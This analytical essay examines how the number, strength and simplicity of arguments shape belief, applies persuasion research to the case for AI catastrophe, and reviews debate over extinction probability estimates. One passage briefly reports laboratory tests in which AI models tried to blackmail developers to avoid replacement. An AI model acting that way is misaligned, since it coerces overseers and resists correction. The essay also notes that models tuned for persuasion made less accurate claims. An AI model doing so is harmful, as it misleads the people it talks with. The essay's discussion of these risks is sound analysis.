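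People might average the features of a product, because it is a single thing, but still add up separate reasons for doing something. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) tested this by comparing lists of ten reasons from real public campaigns with versions that kept only the strongest two or three. Among 34 smokers, the average inclination to quit was 5.36 out of 7 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. Among 107 students, the stated likelihood of voting was 6.25 after three reasons and 5.54 after ten. The samples were small, and only about 7% of the students who received the voting survey answered it. The experiments also measured only intentions, so they don't show whether anyone quit or voted.

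Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found that the result depends on how weak the extra arguments are. In four experiments, participants read either one strong argument for a proposal or the same argument preceded by three or four lesser ones, then rated the proposal from 1 to 5:

| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weaker arguments added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | 4.22 |
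| Rerouting a railway | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health checks, with very weak additions | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Annual health checks, with moderate additions | 3.56 | 4.07 |

The first experiment's result conflicted with those of the other three. Obermaier and Koch noticed that its participants had rated the supposedly weak arguments, such as replacing broken terrace tiles, as moderately strong. They then predicted that moderate arguments would help and very weak ones would hurt, and the health-check experiment confirmed both. The very weak arguments in that experiment included the chance to get out of one's daily routine.

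Obermaier and Koch chose topics that participants knew little about and cared little about and always put the strong argument last. People with firm views on AI or nuclear war might react differently.

### When a weak argument backfires on its own

A single weak argument for a claim can lower belief in it even when there is no strong argument to dilute. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named this the weak-evidence effect. For example, they asked participants how likely it was that hybrid or electric cars would make up at least a fifth of the US fleet by 2025. Participants who first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who had not, although others who judged the credit separately considered it evidence for wider adoption (Brown University, 2011).

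The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In two of the five experiments, participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a prediction came true. The bet is worth taking if the chance is above one in three. Participants who saw weak supporting evidence, such as an endorsement for a candidate in a close race, took the bet less often. Sloman attributes this to people concentrating on the cause they are given and neglecting others. Without the tax credit, they might have thought of petrol prices or better batteries.

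Listeners may instead be reasoning well. A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* argues that people should also consider why someone chose to report evidence. If a prosecutor who wants a conviction offers only one vague witness, the jury can infer that the prosecutor has nothing better.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested that explanation with a game. Two contestants could see five sticks, and each showed one to a judge. One contestant won if the judge decided that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other won if the judge decided that they averaged less. If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, it is evidence for a longer average, but it also means that there is probably no nine-inch stick.

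Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their most extreme stick first. As judges, they were moved in the wrong direction by weak evidence, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 33%, who expected contestants to hold something back, stayed at 50.1. This supports the idea that the effect comes from inferences about the speaker, at least in this game. That idea explains the tax-credit result less easily, since nobody in that question was obviously trying to win an argument.

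If an advocate opens with a minor argument, an audience that expects the best argument first may conclude that there is no better one. The advocate might prevent this by saying that the point is minor and that stronger ones follow.

### When more arguments help

In a 1984 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a compulsory final examination. Weaver, Hock and Garcia report that students who might have to take it the following year found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine specious ones, while students who believed the change was ten years away found the nine more persuasive. According to the Rotman School of Management, students the exam wouldn't affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. The same was true of students it might affect when the arguments were strong, but nine weak arguments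 persuaded them less than three did.

Many people may treat extinction like the examination ten years away, as too distant to require close reading. A long list of arguments could then impress the general public but put off the officials and researchers who read it carefully. The experiment on exercise campaigns fits this pattern. People who enjoy thinking hard were more willing to exercise when given three reasons than when given ten (4.99 against 3.66 out of 7), while the others showed no significant difference.

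A longer case also does better when people compare it directly with a shorter one. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia report four studies in which people averaged when they judged one package alone and added when they saw two side by side. Krüger and colleagues (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, also found that people favoured the larger package more strongly in a direct comparison, and suggest that the comparison draws attention to the extra item. Most readers of a report on catastrophic risk never see a shorter version of it, so they probably average too.

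*How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) describes research by Omair Akhtar and colleagues in which supporters of a cause became more willing to advocate for it after reading weak arguments than after reading strong ones. A movement that chooses arguments by how well they rouse its members could therefore end up with arguments that fail to convince anyone else.

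### Dense information from chatbots

The largest study of persuasion by AI seems at first to contradict the advice to keep a case short. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence.

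Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy, moving opinion by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values moved opinion less than that basic instruction did. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the factual strategy and fewer than 10 with other strategies. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of information accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasion between models.

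These results are compatible with the experiments on averaging. A claim in a chatbot's answer is much smaller than an argument, and ten statistics may all support the same reason, so a listener may take them as one well-documented argument. The claims may also have sounded at least moderately strong, and Obermaier and Koch found that additions help in that case. A chatbot can also respond to each person's objections. This seems to matter, since GPT-4o's conversations were 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message it had written.

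Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the factual strategy may explain part of its success. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. If a model would produce a supporting statistic whether or not a real one exists, the statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1, however precise it sounds. Twenty-five such claims should not change a listener's credence. People cannot check every claim during a nine-minute conversation, so a case packed with information can persuade them even if it has no breadth of evidence.

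### Ten arguments about AI

The research group AI Impacts has listed ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk:

- **Competent non-aligned agents:** people build capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.
- **Second species:** humans dominate other animals through intelligence, and AI could come to dominate humans.
- **Loss of control via inferiority:** people gradually lose control to systems that make better decisions.
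- **Loss of control via speed:** events move too fast for people to steer them.
- **Human non-alignment:** people with vastly more power choose futures that others would consider catastrophic.
- **Catastrophic tools:** AI helps people make extremely destructive technologies.
- **Powerful black boxes:** people rely on powerful systems that they do not understand.
- **Multi-agent dynamics:** competition pushes the world towards outcomes that nobody wants.
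- **Large impacts:** a technology that changes so much could easily change things for the worse.
- **Expert opinion:** many people who know the subject are worried.

If each of the ten arguments had a likelihood ratio of 2 and all were independent, together they would raise a credence of 1% to 91%. If they contained only as much evidence as three independent arguments, they would raise it to 7.5%, and if they all restated one argument, to 2%. The result depends far more on how the arguments overlap than on whether there are eight or ten of them.

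AI Impacts warns that the arguments often share evidence or describe the same path to disaster in different terms. The first four all concern humans losing control to more capable systems, so a reason to think developers can keep such systems obedient would weaken several of them at once. The argument about destructive tools is more independent, since people could use an obedient AI to build them. The argument from expert opinion overlaps with the other nine, because many of the experts became worried after considering them. Expert opinion is most useful to someone who cannot assess the other arguments directly.

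AI Impacts invited readers of a forum to vote on whether each of ten arguments was compelling. One participant was surprised that the argument from expert opinion was doing worst. Others replied that AI experts had a poor forecasting record, or that informed readers should judge the reasons for themselves. Another participant said that none of the ten explained their own concern very well. Most voters already followed the subject and could see all ten arguments together, so the votes cannot show how a newcomer would respond to one argument or to the whole list.

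The meaning of "compelling" was also unclear. One reader proposed asking what probability each argument would justify if it were the only one a person had seen. Asking for the change in percentage points would work badly, because a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a credence of 1% by about one point and a credence of 50% by about 17 points. Asking for the likelihood ratios themselves avoids that problem, but readers would be tempted to multiply them as if the arguments were independent.

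*Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* warns that a popular campaign about AI risk could surround the best arguments with poor ones, and that the public would judge the whole set by its average. Its author suspects that people may even judge a set by its weakest argument, unless they like the speaker. The claim rests on personal experience, but the experiments with very weak arguments give it some support.

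### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Describing exactly how a catastrophe could happen would strengthen the case, but the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that it could also create the danger it describes. Nobody should publish verifiable instructions for making a cheap antimatter bomb, even though they would be far more convincing than a warning that an advanced AI might discover some. Nielsen understands why critics find vague warnings frustrating, but considers the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

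He describes two related problems. First, people cannot spell out a plan that only a superhuman intelligence could invent, so any path they can describe in detail will seem not to need one. Second, a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. If physicists in the early 1940s had shown that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. A forecaster therefore has to state whether a probability assumes that people will heed the warning.

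Nielsen's point affects how much sceptics can infer from the lack of a detailed scenario. Suppose that if a simple recipe for disaster existed, there is a 60% chance that someone would have published it by now. The lack of a published recipe would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and would lower a 10% credence that one exists to 4.3%. If nearly everyone who found such a recipe kept it secret, so that the chance of publication was only 5%, the ratio would be 0.95 and the credence would fall only to 9.5%.

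Secrecy can excuse missing evidence but cannot replace it. If someone claims to know of a danger but will not describe it, listeners have little more to go on than that person's honesty and judgment. Showing the details to a few trusted sceptics would partly help, because others could use the sceptics' reaction as evidence without learning the details themselves.

None of the experiments on averaging, weak evidence or dense information asked people how likely extinction was. They measured prices, intentions, political attitudes and guesses about sticks, mostly within minutes of participants reading something new. The forecasting tournaments measured beliefs about extinction, and months of argument changed them little, but the organisers did not vary how many arguments each person saw. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the strongest argument about AI, that argument plus four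 independent ones, or five versions of that argument, and then ask them for the odds of extinction. Readers who weigh evidence well should respond more to the five independent arguments than to the single argument, and no more to the five versions than to one.

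## How the simplicity of an argument affects belief

People call an argument simple for three different reasons: it needs few claims to be true, it explains an event by few causes, or its text is short and easy to read. Only needing fewer claims makes a conclusion more probable by arithmetic alone. For any two claims A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B),

so dropping B from a prediction can never lower its probability. "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050" is at least as likely as "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 with an engineered virus".

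An explanation with fewer causes is not necessarily more likely. For example, a patient's fever and rash could come from one disease that 1 person in 1,000 has, or from two unrelated diseases that each affect 1 person in 20. About 1 person in 400 has both, so the explanation with two causes is 2.5 times as likely.

Shortening an argument doesn't affect how likely it is to be right unless it also changes what has to be true. "AI will be far more capable than people, so it will probably destroy them" is one sentence, but it also depends on AI having some reason to destroy people and on nobody being able to stop it. A longer version may only state those premises, or it may add definitions and examples that could be wrong without affecting the conclusion.

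### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than its ending

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people, mostly professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as high. A question about oil gave a similar result, as did one about floods that went to students:

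| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The figures, which are geometric means, show the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy in these cases to the causal link between the two events. To test this, they asked about a randomly chosen man. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share fell to 29%.

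Adding a motive also made a claim seem more likely. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. That rose to 50% when the statement said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, even though this version excludes other motives, such as revenge and self-defence. A story in which AI kills people might likewise seem more believable if it says the AI does so to stop them from switching it off.

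### What the experiments do and do not establish

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The gap shows that at least one group was wrong on average, but it doesn't show which. If 0.47% was about right for the invasion and the suspension together, the other group underestimated the chance of a suspension by a factor of at least three, perhaps because few of them thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and help to set bounds on a probability. For example, if a story has a 0.47% chance of happening, its ending must have at least that chance. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because a chain of likely steps can seem more probable than a failure that is equally probable but could happen in many unlikely ways.

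The forecasters may also have answered a different question. *From is to ought, and back*, a review of how researchers judge reasoning, lists several ways people might misread such statements, including taking "x and y" to mean "y, assuming x". If an invasion had a 2% chance and would lead to a suspension 20% of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4%, but someone who read the question this way would answer 20%. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that people deliberately adopt this reading, but think the higher number pulls their answers upwards.

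Most of the dispute has been about another problem, in which people read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most people then judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that "and" was ambiguous. For example, "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Hertwig and Kahneman designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, separate groups each estimated how many of 100 women like Linda would fit one of several descriptions. The wording "and are" was meant to rule out Hertwig's looser meaning.

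| Description | With one unrelated item | With no other items | With five other items | 2021 replication, no other items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The clearer wording removed the effect only when participants judged a description by itself. The replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), had 1,032 people judge descriptions in this way and found the effect under both wordings. Ambiguity therefore looks like a poor explanation for the effect in Linda's case. But the effect did not appear for a second character, a bohemian college dropout called James. People estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 were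 both Republicans and artists, so adding a fitting detail evidently does not make every story more believable.

Another objection is that people who see both statements about Linda take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* reports that the error remained common when the researcher Moro listed the non-feminist bank teller as a separate option. The objection is weak against the Istanbul result because the forecasters never saw the two versions side by side.

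### When people prefer one cause, and when they prefer several

Research on explanations instead examines what people accept as the cause of something that has already happened. Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that each cause one. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

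In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. At one extreme, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the two diseases that each caused one. If the diseases are independent, 67% of aliens have both common diseases and 6.7% have the rare one, so the explanation with two causes is ten times as likely. Yet 39% of students still chose the single disease.

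Lombrozo found that, across all the frequencies she tried, the students behaved as if they had started with odds of about four to one in favour of a single cause, then adjusted correctly for the evidence. The two diseases together had to be about four times as likely as the single cause (95% interval 2.3 to 6) before students were evenly split. 69% of the students could solve a problem that required combining two probabilities, so poor arithmetic alone does not explain the preference. In an earlier study, Lagnado told people outright how likely the combination was, and nobody preferred the simpler explanation when it was less probable.

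A preference for a single cause can also distort people's view of the evidence. In a third experiment, students saw individual aliens instead of reading totals. When the single disease was half as likely as the pair, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was 6.7%.

In work reported by Neuroscience News, the psychologist Vrantsidis stresses the causes that an explanation leaves out. In the extreme case above, the chance that an alien has the single disease and neither of the two common ones is 0.067 × 0.187 × 0.173, or about 0.2%. The chance that it has both common diseases but not the single one is 63%, about 290 times as high. The one-cause explanation is so much less likely because it requires two very common diseases to be absent.

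In later experiments, people sometimes preferred more complex explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults favoured the simpler explanation strongly, modestly or not at all, depending on how the causes and effects were connected. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes experiments with 2,820 participants, whose preference for simple causes often shrank or reversed when they learned how common or reliable the causes were.

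*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* proposes that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. In the paper's experiments, people preferred simplicity more for physical systems than for social ones. An AI catastrophe would involve companies and governments as well as machines, so some audiences may find an account with a single cause too simple.

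This taste for complexity was strong when 90 Americans rated explanations for puzzles such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Some explanations gave one set of causes, some gave another, and some combined the two. On average, 75 of the 90 people rated the combined explanations higher. One set of causes included a fall in China's death rate, but the rate had in fact risen slightly. People may therefore have judged whether the causes would produce the result without considering whether they were real.

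That habit is more dangerous in forecasting, where nobody knows whether any of the causes will occur. Suppose a simple story has one cause, which has a 20% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time. A richer story has three causes, which have a 4% chance of all happening and would together lead to catastrophe 90% of the time. The richer story makes catastrophe seem almost inevitable, but its probability is 3.6%, compared with 6% for the simple one.

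### Easy reading and perceived truth

The same statement can seem truer when it is easier to read. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones. Most people know little about Osorno, so they had little else to base their judgment on. The effect would probably be weaker for claims about AI among readers who already have firm views on it.

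Plain wording does not always make an explanation seem better. Among 24 explanations from a Reddit forum for simple answers, standard measures of readability did not correlate significantly with how good readers thought an explanation was. Longer explanations got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and those with harder vocabulary tended to seem more articulate. These correlations are rough because the sample was so small, and longer explanations may have rated higher only because better writers wrote more.

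It is also easy to confuse an argument's length with its difficulty. *Deadly by Default*, by homosabiens, takes about 8,000 words to explain the danger from AI in language meant for a bright high-school student. A summary for specialists could be a tenth as long and much harder to follow.

### Short and long cases for AI catastrophe

Several writers have tried to reduce the case for AI catastrophe to its essentials. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, argues roughly as follows:

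1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will outperform people at almost every economically or militarily relevant task.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
3. Developers cannot specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do, and can only shape them and hope that the shaping lasts.
4. This can end very badly.

Linch thought that earlier introductions had too many unnecessary details, complicated analogies and replies to insiders' objections, and that they often used jargon or sounded like science fiction. In his own essay, he cut many of his usual hedges because he expected readers to enjoy it more without them. He planned to write 1,000 to 1,200 words but wrote about 2,500, and admits he could not make the essay entertaining without some unnecessary details.

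One such detail is the claim that in 2022 the median AI researcher expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python functions until 2027. That sounds odd, because the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could already write them in 2021. A reader who notices might trust the essay less, but the four steps do not depend on the claim, so it does not change the probability of the conclusion.

The word "can" in the last step makes the conclusion easy to accept, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with it. But Linch also makes a stronger claim, that minds with sufficiently different wants "will reshape the world to suit their purposes, not ours", and this needs more than the first three steps. He argues that AI systems' goals will be "at least somewhat different" from human goals, then assumes they will be "different enough" to cause disaster.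 Grace found a similar gap in the case for AI risk that she examined. The stronger claim also requires that neither people nor other AI systems can stop the ones with dangerous goals. The text has so few qualifications that readers cannot easily tell which of these steps Linch is least sure of.

Sceptics can check whether AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long periods, and can look at the laboratory tests mentioned in the essay, in which models tried to blackmail developers to avoid being replaced. This evidence can help them judge whether the four steps are true, but it cannot show how likely the steps are to end in extinction.

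Lovre's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* uses only two premises. The first is that AI is likely to change life on Earth more in a short time than anything since humans first appeared. The second is that such rapid change is hard to steer when many powerful groups want different things. Lovre concludes that the result could be very bad for people. The argument does not require AI to have goals of its own, so it can still hold if Linch's second step is false. It also covers wars and accidents.

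This argument has only two premises, but it is still hard to satisfy because the first is that AI will bring more change than all of human history. Several modest premises could easily be more probable together than that one. Lovre deliberately gives no likelihood, and considers the possibility alone enough to justify competent government and a deeper understanding of the technology. That may be right for precautions that take little effort and would be useful anyway, but it doesn't help decide whether to accept a pause in AI development, which would have serious drawbacks and might be worthwhile at a 10% risk but not at 0.01%. The argument is also hard to test, because years of safe progress would be compatible with its conclusion.

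Reardon's *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* gives an even shorter version of the argument, that AI risk is every other man-made risk, only faster. If human intelligence produced nuclear weapons and bioweapons, much more intelligence should produce more such dangers sooner. Reardon then lists open questions, including what human intelligence is, whether AI resembles it, and whether such weapons really are products of intelligence. The argument also depends on AI not helping defenders much more than attackers. People disagree about these points, which the one-sentence version leaves out.

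*The basic case for doom* argues that parables and philosophical asides in Yudkowsky's writing obscure a straightforward argument, and points out that readers can accept the danger from AI without adopting his views on decision theory. If the conclusion does not depend on those views, leaving them out gives readers fewer claims to accept without weakening the case.

*AI 2027*, which the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takes the opposite approach and tells a detailed story about a fictional company whose research is increasingly done by AI. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI wipes out humanity. The exact story is improbable because every detail would have to come true, but that ending could be much more likely, because other sequences of events could also lead to it.

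The detail makes a scenario easier to test, because readers can compare dated events with the news long before the final disaster is due. If a predicted event comes a year late, that is evidence against the schedule, but it is evidence against the danger only if the danger depended on the timing. A scenario also supplies causes and motives, which raised people's estimates in the experiments by Tversky and Kahneman. Readers who become more worried may have discovered a path they had overlooked, like a forecaster who had not thought of Poland, or they may have mistaken a vivid story for a likely one. To check, they can estimate the chance of the ending before and after reading, then ask which step in the story justified the change.

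The writers' ideas about what persuades people are mostly untested guesses. Linch thinks his essay may be the best introduction for at least some readers, and asked newcomers to tell him if he was wrong. Comparing readers of his essay with readers of *AI 2027* would not show the effect of length, because the two also differ in their claims, conclusions and style. A test of length would have to present the same premises, evidence and conclusion to two randomly chosen groups, in say 300 words for one and 3,000 for the other. It would also have to measure how well readers understood the argument, since a short version might persuade them only because they missed a premise.

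### Does a strong argument fit in two sentences?

Zoellner argues in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* that a good argument against expert opinion should fit into "a sentence or two", and that each of its claims should be self-evident or backed by evidence. A longer argument depends on more details, any of which could be wrong. Zoellner ignores long lists of reasons entirely, reasoning that anyone can answer 100 worrying points with 100 hopeful ones.

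Zoellner considers the short arguments valid but weak, because they show only that powerful AI could be dangerous. He treats them together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, and says this would raise a 13% chance of doom to 30%. A ratio of 2 would raise it only to 23%, since odds of 13 to 87 become 26 to 87. Reaching 30% would take a ratio of nearly 3.

His own example of a good argument shows the difficulty with counting sentences. He claims that nuclear power costs more than solar power because regulators require it to be as safe as possible, which guarantees it can never be cheaper. He then lists questions this raises, such as how much of the cost comes from regulation and whether other countries build reactors for less. The answers would take many more than two sentences, and without them a reader has little reason to believe the claim.

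One commenter replied that the length of an argument depends on what the speaker and the listener already agree on. Two specialists can discuss in a sentence what a newcomer would need several pages to follow. The commenter added that many details only clarify which argument someone is making, so a mistake in one of them doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false.

Another commenter accepted both points but said that unstated premises still count. This commenter imagined an ideal version of an argument that includes every necessary premise and nothing else. Its probability depends on those premises, however many words a speaker uses. Because the public shares few of the specialists' assumptions, a public argument should stay close to the ideal version. This seems the best answer to Zoellner's test. A long argument may be weak because it needs many doubtful claims, but its word count is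 poor evidence of how many it needs.

A critic of the two-sentence rule argued for doom in one sentence, saying that AI will not have values friendly to humans because nobody knows how to give it any particular values, and most people building it do not take the problem seriously. The critic called this self-evident, but the other commenter objected that it assumed without proof that "human values" are one coherent thing and that AI systems will act on values at all.

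Short arguments for safety have the same weakness. "Companies will fix the problems as they appear" assumes that the problems will appear before they become disastrous, that companies will recognise them and that the fixes will work. One participant in the discussion thought the arguments for survival were as incomplete as those for doom, so he or she started from a risk of about 50%. Zoellner started from the much lower figure he took to be the experts' consensus. When neither side's arguments are strong enough to move people far, their final estimates differ mostly because they started from different figures.

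## How the public and policymakers receive and use the numbers

Most people who hear a probability of extinction never see the argument behind it. For example, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views.

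Other researchers supported the warning. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable", but Harford also quotes him as saying that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

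Within days, Dario Amodei published an essay about pacing the development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted to do the same, according to Ronacher's *P(doom)* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening senators for a briefing. Researchers may say "10%" to mean they are very unsure about something unprecedented, but Axios thinks the public hears a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

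As Hubinger's 10% estimate spread, some of its conditions were dropped. According to GDN Online, he had called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about later ones that might improve themselves. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave the deadline as 2030, but Hubinger had said the next decade. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the wrong date more than doubles the implied risk for that period.

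### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Shendruk objects that researchers have neither an agreed method for calculating figures like Hubinger's nor the data such a method would need, and that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also thinks the debate distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%.

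A disagreement that wide among cardiologists would suggest that some of them were incompetent, because they have records of many similar patients. AI researchers have no such records, so competent ones can easily disagree this much. The spread is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including a very low one. But Shendruk goes too far when she says that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, because educated members of the public did much worse than experts on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions.

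Harford questions what the forecasts are for, noting that people also make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or improve their reputation. He worries that AI draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He adds that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether laptops and game consoles would supply it, so even a perfect forecast could have been useless to the company.

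Harford accepts that forecasts help where data are plentiful, and that AI forecasts of smaller disasters might reveal something about larger ones. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of doom estimates is a good way to begin discussing regulation. The mainframe example supports him if people exchange only their overall estimates. It is a weaker objection to forecasts that break a catastrophe into separate paths, since those make people think about what the future might look like.

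### The case against using the estimates in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could not simply reject. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a good track record, but they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

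Forecasters of AI risk have no adequate comparison class, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Car insurers can look at similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they choose. AI forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

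Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. AI risk depends on how the technology advances and how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

**No forecasters have been validated.** In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. A track record could show whom to trust only if it measured skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who reports it exactly and one who reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts for the exact forecaster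 to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the better Brier score.

Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. On those, the better forecaster gains 0.0025 per question on average under the logarithmic rule, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The number of such questions needed is then roughly

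(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² = 1,080.

This is much easier, although skill at forecasting more ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction. The lack of a comparison class is therefore a more serious problem than the arithmetic of scoring forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But someone who considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.4%. That is 34 times the middle value, but it is the probability that the person's beliefs imply, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

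They accept forecasts of milestones such as AI's economic effects, and they do not want governments to ignore AI risk. But they want policymakers to reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Karger and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in 2022. Some critics propose making institutions more robust instead of estimating the chance of extreme events. Karger and colleagues replied that this is expensive, so governments still have to choose which dangers to prepare for. They added that a government that refuses to state a probability still relies on an implicit estimate, which nobody else can examine.

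A reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can forecast extinction by AI, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it does not follow from the unreliability of the estimates, since someone who also distrusts them could put the burden on the companies that impose the risk.

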